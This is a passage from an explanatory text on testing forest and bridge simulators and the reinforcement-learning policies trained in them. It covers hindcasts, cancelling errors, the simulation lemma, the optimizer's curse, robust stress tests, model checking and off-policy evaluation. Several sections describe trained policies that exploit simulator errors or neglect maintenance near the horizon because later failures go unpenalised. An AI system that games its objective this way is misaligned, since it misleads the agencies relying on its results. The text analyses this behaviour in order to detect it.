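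After ten simulated years, Heureka underestimated growth in the selection-cut plots by about 2 cubic metres per hectare a year, roughly 35 per cent of their measured growth. One possible cause is that the developers calibrated most of its growth models on even-aged stands, where trees compete differently. Another is that the growth data date from the 1980s, and growing conditions may have changed since. A planner who uses Heureka to compare the two systems therefore has a fairly accurate forecast for even-aged forestry and one that is about a third too low for selection cutting. A policy trained in Heureka would tend to avoid selection cutting, while one trained in a simulator that overestimated its growth would tend to favour it.

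The evidence is limited because the plots cover at most 15 years and most of the biases that Grzeszkiewicz and colleagues examined, including those for single species and sizes of tree, were not statistically significant. As with the agency that has 20 pairs of plots, there are so few sites that a bias large enough to change a decision can easily fail to reach significance, so a nonsignificant result is no reason to trust the simulator. A planner also couldn't correct the simulator by adding a third to every forecast for selection cutting, because simulations of the same kind of forestry in Finland and Norway have tended to overestimate growth.

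### Errors that cancel

A simulator can match the records because two of its errors offset each other. Eckes-Shephard, Argles and colleagues (2025), in *Demography, dynamics and data*, looked for this in nine vegetation models that researchers use to simulate forests and their carbon worldwide. In each model, they removed all the trees at one site each in Finland, Poland and Panama and let the forest regrow for at least 420 years. The modelling teams received measurements of biomass and forest structure, which they could use for calibration, but none of growth or mortality rates.

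Most of the models ended with a realistic amount of carbon in the mature forest. But six or seven of the nine, depending on the site, predicted more growth than the median observation. Six to eight predicted too short a turnover time, which is the average time that carbon stays in living wood. Trees in the models grew too fast, and the wood also died too fast. (The paper's summary speaks of underestimated mortality, but its results show wood being lost too quickly. Too little mortality would have added to the excess growth instead of offsetting it.)

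In a mature forest where growth and losses balance, the stock equals yearly growth multiplied by turnover time. Suppose a real forest grows 5 cubic metres per hectare a year, and wood stays alive for 60 years on average. A simulator has it growing 7.5 cubic metres with a turnover time of 40 years:

real forest: 5 × 60 = 300 cubic metres per hectare

simulator: 7.5 × 40 = 300 cubic metres per hectare

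A test that compares only standing volume would find no error in the simulator. But suppose foresters harvest half of the wood that would otherwise die, and that this has no effect on the remaining trees. The harvest would yield 2.5 cubic metres per hectare a year in the real forest and 3.75 in the simulator, so the simulator overstates the benefit of thinning by half.

The remedy is to test growth, deaths and stock separately. Eckes-Shephard and colleagues call calibration on growth and mortality rates "low-hanging fruit" for improving the models. An agency whose foresters have repeatedly measured the same marked trees already has both rates in its records.

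The study also shows that falling "within the observed range" can be a weak test of a model. Thirty years after the trees were gone, the models' predictions for the Finnish site ran from 0.45 to 5.3 kilograms of carbon per square metre, a twelvefold difference. Nearly all the models stayed within the observed range during regrowth because that range combined forests from many places with different soils and climates. A director told that a simulator agrees with the data should ask what predictions would have counted as disagreement.

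Models of managed forests can be tested too, though it is harder. Mahnken, Cailleret and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy, realism and general applicability of European forest models*, compared 13 models with measurements from nine European stands over periods of 13 to 63 years. They gave the models the thinnings that foresters had actually carried out and did not allow calibration to individual sites. The invented agency needs this kind of hindcast. Its foresters thinned in half of past decisions, so if they recorded which trees they removed, an analyst can enter those thinnings into the simulator and compare the predicted growth with the growth that followed.

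The models' errors were smaller for the structure of the forest, such as the height and diameter of its trees, than for the yearly flows of carbon and water. This resembles the Californian result, since the size of a tree reflects many years of growth and changes slowly. Mahnken and colleagues also found that the average of all the models represented the response of daily photosynthesis to weather more realistically than any single model did across all the sites, although individual models did better than the average in several cases. Averaging helps when models err in different directions, so it would have helped much less with the nine vegetation models, most of which overestimated growth.

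### Forecasts published before the events

Even a careful hindcast has a weakness, because the simulator's developers know what happened. They may never have calibrated the simulator on the test records, but they know that a storm came in 2005 or that growth sped up in the 1990s, and they will tend to keep the equations that fit. A forecast published before the events avoids this problem. Few such forecasts from forestry simulators have been checked systematically, but climate science has a good collection.

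*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, dating from 1970 to 2001, with what happened between their publication and 2017. The main count excludes an eighteenth projection, from 2007, because it was too recent to be informative. Of the 17, ten agreed with the observed warming, four predicted too much and three predicted too little.

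A climate projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because it assumes the wrong carbon dioxide emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Suppose a model predicted 0.9 degrees of warming from 1.5 units of forcing, but the world warmed by 0.6 degrees under 1.0 unit. The predicted warming was 50% too high, but the model's response to forcing was right because the ratio is 0.6 degrees per unit in both cases.

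By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. After the correction, five projections that had missed the temperature passed, but one from 1970 that had matched it failed. Several other models from the 1970s had also come close to the right temperature through offsetting errors. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made the predicted warming too fast, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. So errors can cancel in a forecast as well as in a hindcast.

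The count of 14 is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the scientists understood the climate. Someone who had built a sea wall based on one of these projections would have cared about the count of ten, because the wall has to withstand the warming that actually occurs. A forest agency is in the same position as the wall's builder. If growth falls short because the contractor assumed the wrong climate, the agency has less wood than it planned for, even if the simulator's growth equations are correct.

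The standard of agreement was also fairly lenient. Hausfather and colleagues counted a projection as consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. This test follows the convention of presuming a model right until the data contradict it, and it is easier to pass when records are short or noisy. They recognised this problem in the 2007 projection, since ten years of data would have been compatible with almost any projection. Most of the others were compared with several decades of data, which makes their success more impressive.

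This record is good evidence that a model based on well-understood physics can predict decades ahead, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can do the same for forests. Global average temperature smooths out local variations and responds to a few large influences that scientists can measure, whereas the growth of a single stand depends on its soil, its history and whether beetles arrive.

The agency can still use the method. Its old management plans may contain growth forecasts from the 1980s or 1990s, which an analyst could compare with later measurements. The agency should also store a working copy of the contractor's simulator, together with the weather and storms it assumed. If growth in the first decade is 3.5 instead of the forecast 4.5, the staff of 2036 can rerun the simulator with the actual weather. If the rerun gives 3.5, the assumptions about weather were wrong, but if it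 still gives 4.5, the fault is probably in the simulator.

### Whether anyone can validate a simulator

Some critics think no amount of such testing justifies calling a simulator "validated". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes the best-known case for this view. It discusses models that governments used to support decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste, which has to stay contained for far longer than any record of the site covers.

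They argue that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where they have fixed every relevant element themselves. Natural systems are open. A forest simulator needs data on soil that nobody has measured completely, and it leaves out processes that may turn out to matter. Failed predictions show that something in the simulator is wrong, but successful ones do not prove it right, because a different simulator might have made the same predictions, or two errors might have cancelled unnoticed. The errors in the nine vegetation models, for example, came to light only because someone had withheld the growth and mortality data.

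Oreskes and colleagues also criticise the common practice of calibrating a model on one set of data and "verifying" it on another. The match with the second set is usually poor at first, so the modellers adjust the parameters until it improves. This makes the second set part of the calibration rather than a test. The agency can guard against this by allowing only one attempt for each set of records it holds back. If the contractor changes the simulator after a failure, the next test needs new records.

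Their last objection is that a model that matches the records may still fail in the future, because an error too small to notice over thirty years can become large over a hundred, and conditions may change in ways the records don't contain. They accept that successful predictions support a model, and that many varied successes support it more than a few similar ones. But they call this support "confirmation", which is always partial, and object to words that suggest to officials that the matter is settled.

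Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, argues that validation need not mean truth. Engineers call a model valid when it meets stated performance requirements for a stated use. By this definition, whether a simulator passes depends on whether its predictions are accurate enough for that use, however complete its account of the underlying biology. Before the test, the modeller has to specify the model's purpose, the criteria it must meet and the context of use. Rykiel considers failure to state the criteria the most common problem with ecological models.

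The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Rykiel accepts that a match with data can't show a model's scientific content to be correct, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that testing can give reasons to rely on one model more than another. For an official who has to decide, Rykiel's definition is the more useful, because "Is the simulator true?" has no practical answer, while "Does it predict the effect of thinning to within 0.3?" does. After a successful test, the invented agency might record this:

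The simulator is acceptable for comparing thinning with waiting in spruce and pine stands between 20 and 80 years old. In trials between 1990 and 2025 that the developers had not used for calibration, it predicted the difference in growth over ten years to within 0.3 cubic metres per hectare a year. Nobody has tested it on peat soils, in mixed stands or in a warmer climate.

But under Rykiel's definition, a model is valid only in the context in which it passed its tests, and it has to be tested again if that context changes. The forecast for the first decade of the fifty-year policy largely meets this condition, because the climate and the forest will still resemble those of the trials. By the 2060s, the climate will probably have changed and the policy will have produced stands unlike any in the records, so the forecast for that period does not meet it. The agency can recalibrate the simulator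 as new measurements arrive, but in 2026 it has no way to test the forecast for those later decades. They matter most, because the candidate policy's entire advantage is expected to come after 2036.

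## Testing the policy in simulators that are partly wrong

A simulator that has passed its hindcast can still give a bad policy a high score. The hindcast measures the simulator's average error on forests like those of the past. The contractor's AI system then searches the same simulator for the policy with the highest score, and a policy can score highly by leading to situations where the simulator overestimates the results.

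Suppose the invented agency's simulator leaves out the wind damage that follows when foresters thin a stand in two successive decades. Foresters have rarely done this, so the records contain few such stands and the simulator passes its test. A policy trained in it would thin twice in a row wherever the extra growth looked worthwhile, perhaps in a thousand stands. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to exploit again and again.

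The guarantees about a policy's value include a factor κ (kappa), the largest ratio of how often the policy reaches a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If the candidate policy produces twice-thinned stands twenty times as often as the records contain them, the error can be up to twenty times as large. If the records contain none, there is no guarantee. An analyst can check for this with little effort by running the candidate policy in the simulator and counting how many of the resulting stands fall outside the conditions in which the simulator passed its test.

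### How a yearly error of 1 per cent adds up

The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on the error in a policy's predicted value when every predicted transition is nearly right. It measures the error in a transition by total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn the simulator's predicted distribution into the true one. If the simulator gives a bridge a 2 per cent chance of failing this year and the true chance is 3 per cent, the total variation is 0.01.

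Suppose a policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 each year for 50 years, the simulator predicts the rewards correctly, and each yearly transition is wrong by at most 0.01. The first year's reward depends only on the present state, so it contains no error. The transition into the second year may put 0.01 of the probability on the wrong state. At that point 49 years of reward remain, so the wrong state could be worth up to 49 more or less than the right one. Each later transition has one year less at stake:

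year 1 to year 2: 0.01 × 49 = 0.49

year 2 to year 3: 0.01 × 48 = 0.48

…

year 49 to year 50: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The sum is 0.01 × 1,225 = 12.25, so the predicted total can be wrong by almost a quarter of the maximum of 50.

The same yearly error can produce a total error of at most 0.45 out of 10 over 10 years, and 49.5 out of 100 over 100 years. The possible error grows roughly with the square of the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, because a longer horizon has more transitions and an error in each can affect more later reward.

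The figure of 12.25 is slightly too pessimistic because it counts some errors twice. Once a simulated bridge has wrongly collapsed, it can't wrongly collapse again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep track of the probability that is still in the right place, which shrinks by a factor of 0.99 a year:

50 − (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹) = 10.5

They also construct a case in which the error is exactly this large, so nobody can improve the limit without further assumptions.

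The limit of 10.5 applies to the error in one policy's predicted value. When someone uses the simulator to choose between policies, it may underrate the best policy by 10.5 and overrate another by 10.5, so the policy that scores highest in the simulator could be up to 21 worse than the best.

Real errors are usually far smaller than this. If a simulator predicts 310 cubic metres in a stand that will hold 300, the predicted state is wrong but its value is nearly right. The lemma is mainly a warning about single-step accuracy figures. A director who hears that a simulator is "99 per cent accurate" should ask whether that means per year or per decade. An error of 0.01 per ten-year step adds up to at most 0.1 out of 5 over the agency's five decisions.

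### A bridge with a yearly failure chance of 2 or 3 per cent

The example of a bridge shows how much of the worst case can occur in practice. A bridge with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year has a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, the same as a forest stand with a 2 per cent yearly risk of storm or fire. If the bridge's yearly chance of failing is 3 per cent, its chance of surviving fifty years is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 per cent.

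If each year the bridge stands earns a reward of 1, the expected totals are 31.8 and 26.1. The difference of 5.7 is a little over half of Lobel and Parr's limit of 10.5. The difference reaches that limit when the real bridge never fails but the simulated one has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, which is essentially the case they constructed.

Records may not show which of the two rates is right. An authority that has 100 such bridges and replaces each one that fails would expect 10 failures in five years at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. Chance could easily produce a difference that large.

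### Why the best-scoring policy tends to disappoint

The contractor picked the candidate policy because it scored best, and choosing this way creates a bias of its own. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When people choose whichever of several options has the highest estimated value, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated as well as options that are good.

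The wiki page *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three options are all worth 0, and the estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option will get, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

Trying more policies makes this worse. Suppose the invented agency's contractor had tried 100 policies, none better than current practice, so that each would truly yield growth of 5.0. If the errors in their scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of the 100 will score about 5.5 on average, so luck alone would produce the contractor's forecast. Reinforcement learning may try many thousands of policies. Their errors aren't independent, because the policies resemble each other, but the algorithm moves towards higher scores whatever causes them.

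The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ a lot, because the option that scores highest then tends to be the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some of the figures on this point because the original simulation contained an error, but the pattern held.

Some errors come from chance events in the simulation, such as a series of mild winters, and an analyst can remove most of these by rerunning the winning policy with new random weather. But a simulator that exaggerates the response to thinning will do so in every rerun, so the analyst has to score the policy in simulators it was not trained on.

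Those simulators should be built on different data or equations, since several models can share an error, as most of the nine vegetation models did in overestimating growth. The analyst should also run current practice in each simulator and compare its result with the policy's. Without that comparison, a simulator that overpredicts all growth by 27 per cent, as the Forest Vegetation Simulator did in California, would seem to confirm the forecast. If the contractor retrains the policy after a failure, the agency needs new simulators, just as it would need new held-back records.

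Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to adjust the estimates downwards using Bayesian statistics. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers do this with a hierarchical model, which treats the options as members of a group and uses the whole group to judge how far to trust each estimate. In the simplest case, where the true gains of the candidates scatter around zero,

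expected true gain = predicted gain × v / (v + e)

where v is the variance of the true gains and e the variance of the errors. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors one of 0.2, the predicted gain of 0.5 shrinks to 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.1, which is below the agency's required 0.2. If both standard deviations are 0.2, it shrinks to 0.25 and the policy passes. The agency doesn't know how much the true gains vary, so the formula can't settle the matter. But it does show that the contractor should report how many policies it tried.

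### A stress test in several simulators

To average the results of several plausible simulators, an agency must assign each one a probability, and often nobody can defend any particular set of probabilities. Researchers call this deep uncertainty. An agency in this position can use robust decision making, a family of methods in which it compares how each policy performs under many assumptions and looks for one that does acceptably in all of them.

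For the invented agency, the analyst would first collect simulators that all fit the records but differ in some important way. The analyst would then run the candidate policy, current practice and the fixed-density rule in each simulator and calculate each policy's regret, which is the best policy's result in a given simulator minus that policy's own result. The table shows growth in cubic metres per hectare a year, with regret in brackets.

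| Simulator | Candidate policy | Current practice | Fixed-density rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's | 5.5 (0) | 5.0 (0.5) | 5.2 (0.3) |
| Weaker response to thinning | 5.2 (0) | 5.0 (0.2) | 5.1 (0.1) |
| Drier climate | 4.7 (0) | 4.5 (0.2) | 4.6 (0.1) |
| More wind damage after thinning | 4.1 (0.6) | 4.7 (0) | 4.4 (0.3) |
| Average growth | 4.88 | 4.80 | 4.83 |
| Lowest growth | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
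| Largest regret | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The candidate policy has the highest average. Current practice has the best worst case, so it ranks first under the max-min criterion. The fixed-density rule has the smallest maximum regret, so it ranks first under the minimax regret criterion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of climate economics, covers both criteria as ways to find strategies that are less sensitive to wrong assumptions. Neither criterion is correct in general, so the agency should choose its criterion before it sees the table.

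The table is most useful for its fourth row, the only one in which the candidate loses to current practice. The analyst can now search for the exact conditions under which this happens, by running both policies in perhaps 1,000 versions of the simulator with different storms, climates and responses to thinning. Suppose the candidate's gain in these runs comes to roughly

gain = 0.5 × k − 0.3 × s

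where k is the true response to thinning as a fraction of the response in the contractor's simulator, and s is the number of extra severe storms in fifty years. With one extra storm and a full response to thinning, the gain falls to 0.2, the least the agency would accept. With one extra storm and a response of 0.6, it disappears. The director can take these conditions to a forest scientist and ask how likely they are. The contractor might also forbid thinning on exposed ridges and run the test again.

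Dann and colleagues propose a more systematic search. They train a second policy whose only reward is the simulator's error, so it learns to reach situations where the simulator is most wrong. Developers then collect data in those situations. In experiments on simple control tasks, this reduced the error in the situations that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method needs real outcomes to measure the error against, and a forest produces those slowly. An analyst could instead compare the simulator with a second one and train the second policy to find where their predictions differ most.

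A stress test can't reveal a danger that every simulator leaves out. *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection* (Estrada-Garcia and Shen, 2026) plans inspections for test cases based on the roads and storm sewers of Sioux Falls, where one failure can spread to neighbouring parts. Plans that allowed for this spread cost less when failures did spread. The plans cover a series of work shifts, so an operator who had overlooked the spread would soon notice. A forest agency might not notice a similar omission for decades, so its simulators should differ in which processes they include as well as in their parameter values.

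### One hundred climate policies in one hundred possible worlds

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They combined parts of published models into 100 models of the climate and the economy. The combinations included five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, five estimates of the damage from warming, and different assumptions about removing carbon dioxide from the air.

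They calculated the best path of emission cuts for each model, which gave them 100 policies. They then ran every policy in every model and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 pairs. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A policy that maximises the average result over all 100 models, treating each as equally likely, reaches net zero almost thirty years later.

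The two answers differ so much because emitting too much leads to more regret than emitting too little. When a policy emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much, the average regret was about four times as high as when it emitted 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets mostly occurred when a policy cut emissions slowly in a model where warming permanently slows economic growth. Under the robust policy, the expected temperature peaked at 1.8 to 2.6 degrees above the pre-industrial level, depending on the model, compared with 1.8 to 5 degrees across all 100 policies.

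Minimax regret is open to the objection that it lets the most extreme model determine the choice, so Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the smallest average regret. That policy also reached zero in 2050, though it was slower to start removing carbon dioxide afterwards. This agreement makes the result for the next few decades more convincing, but both criteria depend on which models are in the set. Without the models in which damage to growth is permanent, the case for rapid cuts would probably be weaker. The method doesn't require assigning probabilities to the models, but someone still has to decide which ones are plausible enough to include.

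The study's policies are also fixed at the start and don't change with new information. A government that learned in 2040 that damages were mild could slow its cuts, so a flexible policy might have lower regret. Rennels and colleagues leave this for later work. The invented agency can revise its policy every decade, but felling is irreversible, so its mistakes may be similarly lopsided.

### Model checking a policy for three bridges

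Each simulated run shows one possible future, so a test based on runs can miss rare disasters. Model checking instead calculates the exact probability of an event across every future the model allows. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the model-checking tool of the same name to a policy that repairs three bridges over 20 years.

Each bridge has a condition between 9 (excellent) and 0 (failed), on the scale that American inspectors use. A neglected bridge drops by at most one level a year, and drops faster as its condition gets worse. Each year the policy chooses one of four actions for each bridge: doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. The budget is 10 units for every four years. As long as no bridge has failed, the reward each year is 1 minus a penalty for cost. Gross trained the policy with PPO in 10,000 simulated runs.

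The tool starts from the first year and looks up which action the policy takes there. It adds every state that could follow, with its probability, and repeats this until no new states appear. Because the policy picks a single action in each state, the result is a Markov chain, a network of states and probabilities with no choices left in it. The chain built to study failure had 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, compared with about 51 million transitions in the full model, which includes every possible action. The tool then calculates the probability of reaching a failed state.

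| Event within 20 years | Probability under the trained policy |
|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55 per cent |
| A bridge reaches critical condition or worse | 11.9 per cent |
| A bridge reaches poor condition or worse | 36.2 per cent |
| The budget falls to exactly zero | about 1 in a million |

Checking the full model showed that the lowest attainable probability of each event was 0 per cent. By comparing the trained policy's failure rate of 3.55 per cent with that minimum, the director of a bridge authority would know that training had missed a safer policy. Without the comparison, 3.55 per cent might have looked respectable.

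Gross reads the last row as a sign of cautious spending, but it may not be. The action the policy chose in the most states, minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third, costs 4 units. After two years, 2 units are left, which is too little to pay for a third year, yet the budget has not fallen to zero. A model checker tests only the property it is given, so people also need to check that the property is the one they meant to test.

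Gross also measured how strongly the policy's output responds to small changes in each input. When bridge 1 was in the worst condition, its condition had the most influence, as it should. But it also had the most influence when bridge 2 was the worst, and when bridge 3 was the worst, bridge 3's own condition ranked sixth of the seven inputs. This kind of influence is only a clue to how a policy works, since the probability of failure hardly changed when Gross replaced the exact condition of bridge 1 with three coarse levels. Still, the ranking is a reason for an engineer to check whether the policy neglects bridge 3.

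Another test gave the policy a false date, so that every year looked like one of the last four, and the probability of failure rose to 7.5 per cent. The policy had learned to do less maintenance near the end because it was not penalised for bridges that failed after year 20. The analyst found this further example of the missing final value problem by testing the policy, without waiting for any bridge to age.

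### What the proof covers

The figure of 3.55 per cent is exact for this policy in this model because it accounts for every sequence of events that the model allows. But Gross invented most of the transition probabilities and took only those for conditions 4 to 7 from an earlier study, which estimated them for the stay cables of a single bridge. As Gross warns, the figure therefore does not describe any real bridge.

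By the simulation lemma, if each yearly transition is wrong by 0.01, the probability of any outcome after 20 years can be wrong by up to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percentage points. The true chance of failure could then be above 20 per cent, although the proof contains no mistake. An authority should repeat the check with a range of transition probabilities, as in any other stress test.

The model also assumes that inspectors rate every bridge correctly, but real inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* handles this for the Virginia network by giving the policy a probability for each possible condition instead of a single rating, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

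The findings about the policy's behaviour may be more reliable than the percentages, because a policy that neglects bridge 3 or cuts maintenance near the end could well do the same in a more realistic model. Gross suggests using small models to find such faults. The main obstacle to checking larger systems is the number of possible conditions, which grows tenfold with every extra bridge. The invented agency could therefore check its policy on a few neighbouring stands but not on all 3,000.

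### Bridge rules that engineers can read

Gross tested a neural network policy, and engineers can learn what it does only by probing it. Moayyedi and Yang trained a policy for steel bridge girders that they could reduce to a single readable rule (*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, 2026).

The simulator uses a Markov deterioration model, the usual kind in bridge management. Inspectors record what share of the girders is in each of four conditions. Each year, 6.2 per cent of the steel in the best condition drops to the second, 6.4 per cent of the second drops to the third, and 11.1 per cent of the third drops to the worst. Untreated steel therefore takes about 41 years on average to go from best to worst. These rates come from a study published in 1998. The model ignores how long the steel has already been in its present condition,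 which is convenient but not quite realistic.

With a 200-year horizon and discounting at 3 per cent, whatever happens after the end hardly counts. Moayyedi and Yang also started the training runs from random conditions, with an average of 11 per cent of the steel in the worst state, whereas the 222 Oregon bridges in their data had almost none in that state. This trained the policy on decay that today's bridges have yet to reach.

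They trained the policy as a decision tree with soft branches, which a learning algorithm can adjust gradually. During training, they sharpened the branches into yes-or-no questions and penalised unnecessary ones. Afterwards they removed the branches that made no difference, which left one question:

repair if 5.72 × (share in best condition) − 0.663 × (share in second condition) ≤ 3.88; otherwise do maintenance

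In practice, the readable rule is to repair the girders when less than about 70 per cent of the steel is in the best condition. In 1,000 simulated tests, its average lifetime cost was 1,594 units per element, about 3.5 per cent more than the 1,541 for a neural network with 4,745 adjustable numbers. In a separate round of tests, the rule cost 1,591, while policies from two conventional methods cost 1,759 and 2,133.

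An engineer can easily see that the rule never replaces a girder and never leaves one alone. Even if all the steel is in the worst condition, the rule calls for a repair costing 100 units instead of a rehabilitation costing 1,000. This makes sense only if cheap repairs work as well as the simulator assumes, improving half of the worst steel by one condition level each year. An engineer who doubts this knows which number to question. If the policy were a neural network, the same assumption would be just as important but much harder to find.

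Engineers can also change a readable rule. Moayyedi and Yang added a requirement that an agency might have, to rehabilitate the girders whenever more than 10 per cent of the steel is in the worst condition. The average cost in the simulator fell slightly, from 1,591 to 1,561. The drop could be chance, but the safeguard did not raise the average cost. Moayyedi and Yang still advise against using their policies directly until bridge owners have examined the assumptions about deterioration, repairs and costs.

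The director of the invented agency could ask the contractor for a readable version of the thinning policy and for its score in the same simulators. On growth of 5.5 cubic metres per hectare a year, a loss of 3.5 per cent would be 0.19 cubic metres, more than a third of the predicted gain. The remaining gain of 0.31 would still exceed the required 0.2, and foresters could check the readable version against what they know about their own stands.

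## Estimating a new policy's results from past decisions

So far, every forecast for the candidate policy has come from a simulator. The invented agency also has records of what its foresters did in each stand and how the trees then grew. In some stands, the foresters will have done what the candidate policy would have done. Off-policy evaluation uses the results from those stands to estimate the policy's value without simulating tree growth or trying the policy out.

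Such an estimate is often worthless for decisions that take decades to show results, and the director needs to be able to tell when it is. It is persuasive because a contractor can present it as evidence from the agency's own forest.

### Giving past decisions new weights

The idea is easiest to see with a single decision. Suppose that foresters thinned half of a group of similar stands and left the other half alone. Over the next decade the thinned stands grew 45 cubic metres per hectare and the others 50. The candidate policy would thin 80 per cent of such stands, so thinned stands are too rare in the records to represent it. The analyst corrects for this by giving each thinned stand a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and each unthinned one a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4:

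0.5 × 1.6 × 45 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 46

The candidate policy would have produced an average of 46. This method is called importance sampling.

With several decisions in a row, the weights multiply. Let c(a|s) be the probability that the candidate policy takes action a in state s, and p(a|s) the same probability for the past policy. A history of five decisions then has the weight

w = c(a₁|s₁)/p(a₁|s₁) × c(a₂|s₂)/p(a₂|s₂) × … × c(a₅|s₅)/p(a₅|s₅)

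and the estimate from n histories is

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

where G is the total growth in each history. The formula contains nothing about soil, weather or how trees respond to light, because these affect a stand in the same way whichever policy chose the action. The analyst therefore needs no model of the forest.

Growth in the first decade can't depend on what foresters did in the fourth. The per-decision version uses this fact and weights each decade's growth only by the decisions made up to then. As Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, write it, the estimate is the average over all histories of

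W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + W₄r₄ + W₅r₅

where r is the growth in one decade and Wₜ is the product of the first t ratios.

Both versions rest on two assumptions. The first, called overlap, is that whenever the candidate policy might take an action, past foresters sometimes took that action in the same situation. Otherwise p is zero and there are no records to reweight. The second is that the records contain everything that influenced both the foresters' choices and the later growth.

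### Ninety-four matching stands, or three, or none

Suppose the agency's records go back fifty years, so each of the 3,000 stands has a complete history of five decisions, and each past choice between thinning and waiting was effectively random, with equal odds. The candidate plan is to thin, wait, thin, wait and wait. A stand's history matches this plan with a probability of 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32, so about 94 stands match. Each matching stand gets a weight of 32, and the rest get zero.

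| Decisions in fifty years | Chance that a history matches | Matching stands out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one per decade) | 1 in 32 | about 94 |
| 10 (one every five years) | 1 in 1,024 | about 3 |
| 50 (one per year) | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | none |

The numbers are the same for a policy that responds to each stand's condition, as long as it makes one definite choice in each situation, because the forester had an even chance of making the same choice at every decision.

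Ninety-four matching stands may be enough to detect the gain of 25 cubic metres per hectare that the contractor predicts. If fifty-year growth varies between stands with a standard deviation of 50 cubic metres per hectare, the average of 94 stands has a margin of error of about 10. But the formula above is less precise, because it divides by all 3,000 histories however many match. If 104 stands happen to match instead of 94, the estimate rises by 11 per cent, or 30 cubic metres. Analysts therefore often divide by the sum of the weights instead, which introduces a small bias but in this example reduces the typical error from about 28 cubic metres to about 5. With only three matching stands, the typical error is still about 29.

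All three rows of the table cover fifty years, so the number of decisions matters as well as the number of years. A bridge authority that chooses among four actions every year for 20 years has a shorter horizon than the forest agency but a much harder problem. Each bridge has 4²⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about a trillion.

Only decisions on which the two policies differ cause this problem. If past foresters had a 95 per cent chance of making the candidate's choice each year, about 230 of the 3,000 stands would match the candidate's choices in all fifty years. Records are therefore much more useful for evaluating a small change to current practice than a radical one. Guo and colleagues prove that if the new policy changes only one short part of the sequence of decisions, the unchanged parts cancel out of the weights.

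They also show that grouping decisions helps. If foresters chose between complete ten-year programmes, each programme counts as one decision, and fifty yearly actions become five choices. In a simulated taxi task, grouping reduced the error by about a factor of ten. But the foresters must actually have chosen between the same programmes in the past, so an analyst can't get the benefit by relabelling the records of foresters who reconsidered every spring.

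### Why the error can grow exponentially

Guo and colleagues use an example much like the agency's to prove how bad the problem can get. A process has H steps, with two possible actions at each. The reward is 1 if someone takes the first action at every step, and 0 otherwise. The candidate policy always takes the first action, so its true value is 1. The past policy chose each action with probability 1/2 at every step.

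A history matches with a probability of 1 in 2ᴴ and then counts for 2ᴴ, so the estimate is right on average. Its variance from n histories is

(2ᴴ − 1) / n

With 3,000 histories, the typical error is 0.10 for five steps and 0.58 for ten. Keeping it at 0.10 would take about 3,100 histories for five steps, 102,300 for ten and more than 100 quadrillion for fifty. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate exactly right once one history matches the new policy's decisions, but getting a match is likely to take on the order of 2ᴴ histories, where H is the number of steps.

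Although this method is right on average, with fifty steps almost every agency that tried it would get an estimate of zero. The average comes out right only because, very rarely, an agency would get an enormous estimate. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem, because the calculation also gives zero when every weight is zero.

### Estimators that avoid the long product

Two stands can reach the same condition by different routes. One forester thins at ages 30 and 50, another only at 40, and at age 60 the stands may be alike. Importance sampling gives both a weight of zero unless they followed the candidate's plan from the start. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, ignore the route and weight each record by how much more often the candidate policy would produce that state and action:

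weight = d_c(s)/d_p(s) × c(a|s)/p(a|s)

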